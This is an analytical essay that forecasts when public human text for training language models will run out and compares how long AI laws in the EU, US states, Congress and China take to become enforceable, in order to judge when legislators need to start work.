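| Training set in April 2024 | 15 trillion | 30 trillion → end of 2026 | 7.5 trillion → mid-2028 | 1.6 years |
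| Yearly growth of the stock | none | none | 10% → early 2028 | 0.4 years |

The growth rate affects the date most, even though the stock is far more uncertain. A tenfold range in the stock moves the date by less than three years, because exponential growth quickly covers a factor of ten. Villalobos and colleagues also find that adding closed platforms and private messages to the web could raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half.

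The lower alternative growth rate in the table comes from the 2022 study, which found that language training sets doubled every 15.8 months. The higher one, 3.7-fold a year, is Epoch AI's current estimate for language models in general. That is a poor rate to project forward. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, it would require compute to grow by 3.7², or about 14-fold, every year, almost three times as fast as it has. The rest of the growth in data must have come from training on more tokens per parameter, and developers have less reason to keep raising that ratio as training runs become more expensive.

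The date also depends on the starting figure for GPT-4's training data. Epoch AI's table lists 4.9 trillion data points, not 13 trillion, perhaps because it counts distinct words and leaves out repeated passes. Mixing the two definitions would move the date by about a year.

### Which successor runs out of text

The supply of human writing hardly grows, so if there isn't already enough text to train a particular model, a developer gains little by waiting and will need new methods to train it.

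There is enough data to train a compute-optimal model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. It needs 129 trillion tokens, less than half the central estimate of the stock. Fivefold overtraining raises the requirement to about 290 trillion, just within that estimate, and tenfold overtraining raises it to 408 trillion. A compute-optimal model of the following generation, with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, also needs 408 trillion. There is enough data for either of these last two only if the stock is larger than the central estimate.

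### What developers have disclosed since

The trend held for a year. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3. At that rate, the largest training set would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026. The models in *DeepSeek-V4*, a technical report from that month, were trained on 32 to 33 trillion, slightly fewer than Qwen3. *Motif 3*, from August, describes a training set of 12.5 trillion.

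These figures come from developers with less compute than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and some of their training sets reflect what was easy to obtain. For example, about 70 per cent of Motif 3's text came from collections published by the chip maker NVIDIA. The leading companies may have continued along the trend without disclosing it.

Epoch AI's table has one much larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. If correct, it would put OpenAI about three times above the trend. But dividing the model's estimated compute, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion, so the entry looks like the result of a similar calculation rather than a disclosure. That calculation treats all of the compute as pretraining, so if some went into reinforcement learning, it overstates how much text OpenAI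 had to collect.

One way for a forecaster in December 2026 to update the date is to restart the trend from the largest credibly disclosed training set. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year from 36 trillion tokens at the end of 2026, they reach 300 trillion in spring 2029.

The other approach is to update the projection of training compute. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 54 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that level in two and a half years, in early 2028. However, Grok 4's total includes reinforcement learning, and only pretraining uses up text, so a better starting point is Josh You's estimate that nobody would complete a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Pretraining compute would then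 need to grow another 27-fold, which takes two years at the same rate and again leads to early 2029.

The two results agree partly by luck, since both depend on a restart date that someone has to choose. They are still better supported than 2028, because they account for the recent shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

### How past forecasts have done

People have been predicting a data shortage since 2022. One of the first was the blogger nostalgebraist, whose essay *chinchilla's wild implications* estimated that good text would run out before anyone could train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Researchers and company leaders later made their own predictions, which differ in what they count as running out.

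| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist | 2022 | Too little good text for a model over 1.6 times Chinchilla's size | Wrong by 2024 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, first version | 2022 | High-quality text used up in about 2024 | Training sets reached the predicted limit, but it was not a limit |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10% chance that lack of data stalls scaling | No stall so far |
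| Villalobos and colleagues, revised | 2024 | Effective stock used up in 2028 | Undecided; disclosed sets are behind the trend |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2024 | Data has peaked | Right about supply, too early about use |
| Elon Musk | 2025 | Human knowledge already used up in 2024 | Wrong if taken literally |

Nostalgebraist's limit works out to about 112 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens. Two years later, Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 16 trillion tokens.

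The first version of Villalobos and colleagues' study, which journalists have often quoted, put the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Its median exhaustion date was mid-2024 based on the historical trend and early 2024 based on the compute projection. Llama 3's training data passed that amount in April 2024, so the timing was very accurate. But high-quality text did not run out, because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as the books and papers the estimate had relied on.

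The study underestimated both the growth of training sets and the stock of data, and these errors partly cancelled out. It expected training sets to grow 1.7-fold a year, which would have given about 9 trillion tokens in April 2025, a quarter of the size of Qwen3's training set. Its estimate of the stock was too low by a factor of about 30. At 2.4-fold growth, a stock 30 times as large lasts 3.9 years longer, which accounts for nearly all of the revision of the date from 2024 to 2028.

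The 90 per cent interval around the 2024 date ended in late 2025. It was much too narrow because it covered uncertainty about how much text each category contained, but not about whether those were the right categories. The newer interval could have the same weakness. It would be too early if synthetic text proved much more valuable than experiments so far suggest, and too late if only unusually varied text helps the largest models.

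Journalists usually give 2026 as the year the data runs out, but its meaning differs between the two versions of the paper. In the 2022 abstract, 2026 is the late end of the forecast, and high-quality text would probably run out before then. In the 2024 version, it is the early end of an interval centred on 2028. TRT World cites an academic paper suggesting that public data "could be depleted by 2026". If that refers to the newer version, TRT World is presenting a result with roughly a one-in-ten chance as the main finding.

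TRT World reported Musk's remark, in a January 2025 livestream, that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before. The largest known training sets of 2024 had 15 to 18 trillion tokens, compared with about 100 trillion tokens of good text on the indexed web. Musk may have meant only the most valuable material, such as textbooks, encyclopaedias and scientific papers. Every large developer had probably used most of what it could get of those. But the largest disclosed training set had doubled within four months of his remark.

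Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", and compared data to a fossil fuel. His claim agrees with the evidence on supply, since the indexed web has shown no clear growth in size for years. But it was premature if he meant that developers had already used up that supply.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the only one of the company leaders to give a probability. Villalobos and colleagues report that he put the chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data at 10 per cent. A single outcome can't show whether that figure was right, but, unlike "peak data", it is specific enough to compare with other people's estimates.

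### Three readings of the evidence

Some people think data already limits pretraining. Their best evidence is OpenAI's Orion, whose developers had plenty of text but too little variety. The largest disclosed training sets have not grown since April 2025, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training offered better returns. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) assumes that developers find repeated data increasingly hard to avoid. It keeps the repeated text's share of training tokens fixed and tests which arrangement of that text does the most harm. Researchers would have little reason to study this if fresh text were abundant.

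However, a developer that can't get more text should end up with fewer tokens per parameter than the 20:1 rule recommends, because it would spend additional compute on a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on almost six times as many tokens as the rule gives for its compute, if only its active parameters are counted. Its developers were not short of tokens in general, although they may well have been short of good ones. This reading is persuasive about quality and variety, but much weaker about quantity.

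Like Villalobos and colleagues, others expect the limit to arrive late in the decade. That requires compute to keep growing, as it has so far. In *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing fivefold a year through 2030. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, which together give 5.2-fold growth, consistent with that rate.

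Data centres for such runs also already exist or are under construction. The largest known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running at a third of its top speed, it would complete about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, enough for a compute-optimal run on 200 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. By the same arithmetic, that is enough for about 310 trillion tokens, so a single site could use up the central stock before the end of 2028.

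That would mean dedicating an entire site to one pretraining run. People who expect compute or money to run out before data does doubt that any company will do so, because the chips are also needed to serve customers and run experiments. A six-month run like Orion's cost about half a billion dollars in 2024, and four years of 3.5-fold annual growth would raise that to $75 billion.

Developers have also been making training runs longer, but that can't continue much further. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027 (90 per cent interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute. Without that third, fivefold annual growth would fall to 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)), unless developers bought more chips to compensate. The computing power of the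 AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than that only if the run uses a larger share of the world's chips.

If pretraining compute grows 2.5-fold a year from 10^27 FLOP in early 2027, training will need 300 trillion tokens by mid-2030. A stock of 1,000 trillion would last until 2033. At the other extreme, if compute grows fivefold a year and models are overtrained tenfold, 300 trillion tokens would run out in the second half of 2027.

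A reasonable forecast in late 2026 is therefore 2029, with a range from 2027 to 2033. The range is a judgement based on these cases, not the result of a simulation. Information about training runs has improved, but secrecy has increased and it is uncertain how much compute will go into pretraining, so the range is almost as wide as the one published in 2024.

### What happens after the text runs out

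Developers could continue pretraining after the exhaustion date by enlarging the model without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. When model size and data are in balance and both exponents in the formula for a model's loss are 0.35, half of the avoidable error comes from limited model size and half from limited data. Enlarging the model can therefore remove at most half of the avoidable error.

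If the training set stays at 300 trillion tokens and all additional compute goes into a larger model, a tenfold increase in compute improves the model as much as a sixfold increase would with unlimited text. A hundredfold increase is equivalent to a 19-fold one, and no increase is equivalent to more than about 52-fold. Villalobos and colleagues put this ceiling nearer to 100-fold. By either estimate the early losses are small, and if compute grows fivefold a year, the first tenfold increase would take about 17 months, so an outsider might not notice the shortage until a year or two after it began. Undertrained models are also expensive to run, which would give developers another reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

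Whether AI as a whole slows down depends on those other improvements. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed argument that it would not. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The "intelligence explosion" in the paper's title is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, without a large increase in the number of chips.

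Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. When quantity is short, developers need more of the same data, such as another trillion tokens of web pages. Quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill, and coverage is whether the data includes the skill at all. For example, the web has millions of finished financial models but very few records of how someone built one.

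The exhaustion date accounts only for quantity, which Forethought considers the least serious of these problems once AI systems do the research. Better training methods get the same ability from less compute and text, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. Before that point, a shortage could matter more. Forethought accepts that the limited quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from pretraining and slowed progress in 2025. Reinforcement learning made up for the loss.

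Gaps in data coverage could also delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of computer code to learn from, but hardly any data shows how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

Training data becomes harder to improve once models surpass the best people. Until then, a developer can filter existing text or pay experts for demonstrations, as OpenAI reportedly did when it hired former investment bankers to build financial models. After that, AI systems have to produce better examples than any that exist. Methods invented by AI systems pose a similar problem because nobody will have written about them yet, whereas today's models can work with standard designs partly because people have written millions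 of tutorials, posts and programs about them.

Forethought replies that these difficulties slow every step by a similar proportion and so don't prevent acceleration. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

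The acceleration depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If the factor of 1.5 doubled with each step, to 3 and then to 6, the three improvements would take 18 months each and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, mainly that every new method starts with no existing research and that there are no human examples for any stage above human level. But nobody has observed such a process, and examples good enough to teach a superhuman system might become harder to check at every stage.

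Forethought bases its expectations on how quickly developers have learned to get the same ability from less compute, but it acknowledges that much of this progress may have come from better data. In the small-scale comparison of model recipes and text collections, better text accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, which supports that concern. If the same is true of large models, running out of human text to select from would remove a large part of the progress that Forethought expects.

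Some training methods also outperform others only in larger runs with more data. Forethought says this could plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, but counts it as a shortage of compute. The distinction between a shortage of compute and a shortage of data isn't clear-cut here, because a method that needs more compute and more text would still be unusable if only compute increased.

For the next few years, Forethought's more modest claim is the better supported one. Developers have already offset one shortage by changing methods, and Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen faster since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Villalobos and colleagues also expect developers to overcome the data shortage, because a company that spends billions on chips will pay a great deal for data once data becomes the constraint. Legislators who expect AI progress to pause at the exhaustion date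 are therefore probably wrong.

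## Measuring how long law takes

Recent AI rules have taken between 4 months and more than 79 months to go from a first formal text to an enforceable duty. The fastest is a Chinese administrative measure, and the slowest is the EU's requirements for high-risk uses of AI. In the EU, more than half the time comes after the law passes, so measuring only the legislative debate would badly underestimate the delay.

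### Dating the stages

Passage, application and enforcement are fairly easy to date from official records if the dates are for a single duty rather than the whole law. Passage therefore starts with the first formal text that contains the duty, which may be later than the original proposal. Enforcement takes no time if an existing authority can punish a breach from the day the duty becomes binding.

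Recognition and drafting are harder to separate, because sponsors often say nothing in public until they introduce a bill. California is an exception, because state senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and introduced the full bill almost five months later. The table combines the two stages and counts from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This starting date is a convention, and counting from June 2020, when GPT-3 became available, would add about 30 months to each figure in the first column.

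All figures are in months. The totals come from exact dates, so they can differ by a month from the sum of the stages.

| Rule | Recognition and drafting | Passage | Application | Enforcement | First text to enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| EU, amending law of 2026 | not applicable | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| US agency rule under an existing statute (estimate) | varies | 12 to 24 | varies | 0 | 12 to 24 |
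| California, SB 1047 and SB 53 | 14 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 27 | 10 | 12 | not yet known | at least 22 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 0 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 44 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | began before ChatGPT | 38 | 42 | not yet known | at least 79 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | 44 | 4 so far | – | – | unfinished |

The regulatory lag, counted from ChatGPT's release, is the sum of the first and last columns. It is eight and a half months in China, 37 in California, 44 for the EU's duties on general-purpose models and at least 49 in New York. The lags in California and the EU are closer than their reputations suggest because the EU's process, though much slower, started before ChatGPT appeared.

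### The EU's AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before taking office as president of the European Commission, and the Commission published its proposal 21 months later, on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as ranking job applicants, which left no obvious place for a model with many uses. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added duties for general-purpose models in its version of 6 December 2022. It had been discussing them since 2021, so ChatGPT's release a week earlier was not the cause. Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final terms that December. The law spent 38 months in the legislature, until June 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models were there for the last 18.

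The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The article on fines did not take effect on that date, according to the amended text quoted on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the Commission could not fine a developer until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so the gap between release and binding duties could reach 53 months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. GPT-5 had no such gap because it came out five days after the duties began.

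The high-risk duties cover AI used in areas such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The postponement, enacted in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Legislators considered the matter urgent, so the regulation took effect three days after publication instead of the usual 20. A few more weeks of negotiation would have left companies bound by duties that both Parliament and the Council had agreed to postpone.

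The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that have to supervise companies were late.

The standards matter because the AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an appropriate level. A technical standard turns that phrase into procedures an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. The European Commission then reviews them, and if it publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2026 as the expected date for the first standards, with the review still to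 follow.

The standards bodies missed a deadline in autumn 2025, as IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts. Several members of the responsible committee warned that this shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The need for consensus is also one reason for the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, points to the committee's unusual size and diversity, its limited resources, and requirements that no existing international standard covers.

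Late standards gave the EU a reason to postpone the duties but did not force it to, because the duties could legally apply without them. Companies may comply without a standard, but each would have had to work out for itself what the general phrases mean, and regulators in 27 countries might have disagreed. The legislature decided that these problems were not worth accepting.

The Commission had first proposed a flexible start, with the duties applying at most 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties now can't start early if the standards arrive on time. They may also start late, because the same pressure for delay will return if the standards slip by another year. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen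 Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly bought time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

The EU can act faster when a suitable law is already in progress. Legislators used the amending law to ban AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the amending law.

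### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 and the legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which they delivered in June 2025. In July, Wiener added transparency duties based on their work to another bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. California's attorney general can enforce it, so the state did not have to create an authority first.

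New York's legislature took only about three months to pass the RAISE Act, from March to June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for another six months before signing it in December. The law's duties apply from 1 January 2027, and it places oversight in a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has to hire staff.

In both states, reaching agreement with the governor took longer than the legislature's work on the successful bill. A forecaster who looks only at the dates of legislative votes would miss this.

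### Congress and the preemption dispute

Congress has not yet passed a safety law for the largest models. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. Several other parts cleared the House Science Committee that month, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

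The November elections changed who controls Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end Senate debate on a contested bill, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number, and may do so without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the latest changes.

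Preemption, the most disputed part of the legislation, affects regulatory lag because a federal law could cancel state rules that have already been through all five stages. If it canceled them on the day it passed, and an agency then needed a year or two to write the federal rules, the lag would start again from a later date and developers would meanwhile have fewer duties than before.

Industry groups want one national rule because state laws differ. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The bill count is better evidence than the savings estimate that state laws differ,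 although few of those laws concern the safety of the largest models. Trahan's office named only California, New York and Illinois as having such laws.

Opponents reply that preemption would remove the only enforceable American rules on these models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) records the dispute's reversals. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the ban would have lasted three and a half generations of models. Under an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025, a task force at the Justice Department is to contest the states' AI laws, and any state whose rules count as "onerous" loses access to part of the federal money for broadband. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national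 standard.

The June draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, but not state laws on how people use them. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version in which the federal rules are a minimum and stricter state laws survive. This version would remove the risk of a gap in California, but it would give the industry much less of what it wants from a federal law.

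### Agencies and emergencies

An American agency that already has the necessary powers can make a rule without a new statute. It usually has to publish a draft, collect public comments, respond to them and publish a final version. A reader commenting on a policy proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this takes 12 to 24 months, and that a new statute followed by such a rule would take four to six years. The reader gave no source, and the estimate may be optimistic. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 16 rules it examined had taken four years on average, with the quickest taking about one year. Companies can sue once a rule is final, and a judge may suspend it while the case continues.

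Congress can pass emergency bills in days, as another reader pointed out, and did so most clearly after the attacks of September 2001 and during the financial crisis of 2008. But those laws mostly gave money or wider powers to existing authorities. A law that imposes detailed duties on an unfamiliar industry also needs definitions, tests and inspectors, and a crisis does little to shorten that work.

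Presidents can sometimes act faster. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, with the first reports due within 90 days. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed. Export controls can also move faster because they are largely exempt from the usual comment procedure. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

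### China's four months

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than a month after Baidu presented the first major Chinese competitor to ChatGPT. The agency and six others issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

Much of this speed was possible because these were administrative measures, labelled "interim", that needed no vote in a legislature. They also relied on laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information that China had passed between 2016 and 2021, and on a registration system for algorithms that had been running since 2022. The agency could enforce the new measures with its existing procedures and staff. The consultation still led the agency to drop some of the draft's strictest demands and exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public.

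The right American comparison is therefore an agency rule, not a statute, and an agency rule takes three to six times as long. China has been slow with statutes too. The government's legislative plan for 2023 included a general AI law, but by 2025 the plan no longer did. Other countries could more easily copy China's method of adding to existing powers than its lack of a contested legislature.

### How much AI improves in the meantime

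The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

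An agency rule takes 12 to 24 months, and at that rate the horizon would double 3.3 to 6.7 times before the rule was finished. It would grow about tenfold in 12 months and a hundredfold in 24. If the agency began work when models could do two-hour tasks, models could do tasks of 20 to 200 hours by the time it finished.

Measured by compute, the change is much smaller. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases 5 to 25 times over the same period, which on a logarithmic scale is about a third to 70 per cent of a 100× generation. An agency can therefore finish a rule within one generation of models even though their abilities have changed greatly in that time.

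The result also depends on which period sets the growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the 12 to 24 months of an agency rule span only 1.7 to 3.4 doublings. Over the 79 months of the EU's high-risk duties, the seven-month rate and the latest rate give results that differ more than a thousandfold, so applying the latest rate to such a long period is meaningless.

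The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

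It is much less clear what the trend means for ordinary work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that models do worse on messier work, and that the human times are those of newcomers to a project, who lack the regular staff's background.

Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark greatly overstates real ability. For work inside AI companies, models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks. Estimates based on the benchmark are 33 to 41 times longer. Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than in the forecasts.

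OpenAI's own figures show faster progress, at least on harder tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two figures for each month suggests that the 50 per cent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate at which it would take about 19 months to double. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent horizons lie far outside the range of those points. But they may explain the disagreement, since they suggest that models are quickly gaining the ability to do long tasks sometimes, while becoming reliable at short ones much more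 slowly.

Which of these matters to a legislator depends on the risk. An attacker who can try 100 times needs only one success, so the relevant measure is the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate or even lower. Reliability matters more to a company that wants to replace its accountants, so a forecast based on the 3.6-month figure would probably predict job losses too early.

The comparison also cannot show that a rule is out of date. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally to a model that can work for two hours and to one that can work for 200. The number of doublings measures how much has changed since drafting began, but someone still has to check whether the change affects anything the rule relies on.

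### Errors in counting

The choice of starting date can change the result more than real differences between legislatures do. SB 53 took 6 months counted from when Wiener added the transparency duties, 12 from the bill's introduction and 23 from the introduction of SB 1047. The longest figure is the best guide for someone planning a new law, because a first attempt may well fail, as SB 1047 did. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took 63 months from the 2021 proposal, but that proposal did not contain them, so 44 months, from a later starting date, is the fairer figure.

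Published accounts don't always use the same event either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act's introduction to June, probably because the discussion draft came out then. The AI Futures Project's reader said the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the financial crisis, passed about 15 months after the collapse, but the president signed it in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

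Dodd-Frank also shows that enforcement can lag years behind passage. It instructed regulators to write several hundred rules, and many were still unfinished five years later. Even a finished rule may not apply to everything it was meant to cover. In the EU, a company that has put a type of high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can generally keep selling it without meeting the duties unless it significantly changes the design, so those systems may never have to comply.

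But counting only new statutes makes the law look slower than it is. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, whether or not AI was involved. Existing copyright law also applied to AI training. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and the court gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement 23 months later, about as long as California took to get from SB 1047 to an enforceable law.

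Courts can be slow too. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in May 2020, a few weeks before OpenAI made GPT-3 available, and the first appeals court ruling on AI training came more than six years later. Copyright law applied to this training from the beginning, but for most of that time nobody knew what it required.

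## Deciding when to start legislating

The latest date to start work on a law is the forecast date minus the time the law will take. If a rule is needed by mid-2028, work on a law as slow as the EU's high-risk duties had to begin in late 2021, while work on one that takes 12 months can begin in mid-2027. But the forecast of when text runs out has moved by about four years, which is longer than most of these laws took. The forecast can give legislators a reason to begin, but they should not write its date into a statute.

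### Subtracting the lag

Developers who cannot get more text have more reason to improve models in ways that training compute does not measure, so a law that uses compute to identify the most capable models will probably need amending by about the exhaustion date. For a rule about 100× models, the relevant date is when the first such model arrives.

The table applies five of the measured lags to the early end, median and late end of the 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, and to the updated central date of 2029. Each entry is the latest month in which the first formal text could appear.

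| Time the law takes | Needed by mid-2026 | Needed by mid-2028 | Needed by mid-2029 | Needed by mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (China's generative AI measures) | March 2026 | March 2028 | March 2029 | March 2032 |
| 12 months (a fast American agency rule) | July 2025 | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2031 |
| 23 months (California) | August 2024 | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2030 |
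| 44 months (EU, general-purpose models) | November 2022 | November 2024 | November 2025 | November 2028 |
| 79 months (EU, high-risk uses) | December 2019 | December 2021 | December 2022 | December 2025 |

In December 2026, a legislature that works at California's speed is four months too late to start on rules for 2028 and has eight months left to start on rules for 2029. If it works at the pace of the EU's high-risk duties, it is a year too late to start even on rules for 2032.

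These dates don't include the time it takes to write a first draft. In California, almost five months passed between Senator Wiener's outline and the bill, so the real deadline for 2029 is closer to March 2027 than to August.

A legislature that decides when to start by subtracting the central estimate of the lag from the central date also has roughly an even chance of being late. A more cautious legislature would count back from the early end of the date range. With the updated range of 2027 to 2033, a legislature working at California's speed should have started in August 2025.

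The forecast's median moved from 2024 to 2028 between the two versions of the study, so it has been less stable than this arithmetic suggests. That four-year shift is longer than every lag in the table except the last. A legislature that relied on the first version would have prepared for a shortage that did not occur.

How much the forecast's uncertainty matters depends on what the law does. A duty to report training runs is useful whether text runs out in 2027 or 2033, so starting early has little downside. A duty with a start year or compute threshold based on the forecast could fail to cover any of the training runs it was meant for if the forecast is wrong. Legislators can therefore use the forecast to decide when to start work and whom to hire, and leave the law's dates and thresholds to be adjusted later.

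### The Collingridge dilemma

Legislators who start early also know less about what they are regulating. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, companies, customers and investors depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

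Collingridge's remedy is less well known than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, because nobody can foresee all their effects. This means keeping several options open and preferring projects with low fixed costs. Collingridge studied cases including nuclear power and the American space shuttle, and the warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The data centres used to train the largest models have all four.

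The same test applies to laws. By Collingridge's standard, the original deadline for the EU's high-risk duties was an expensive decision to correct.

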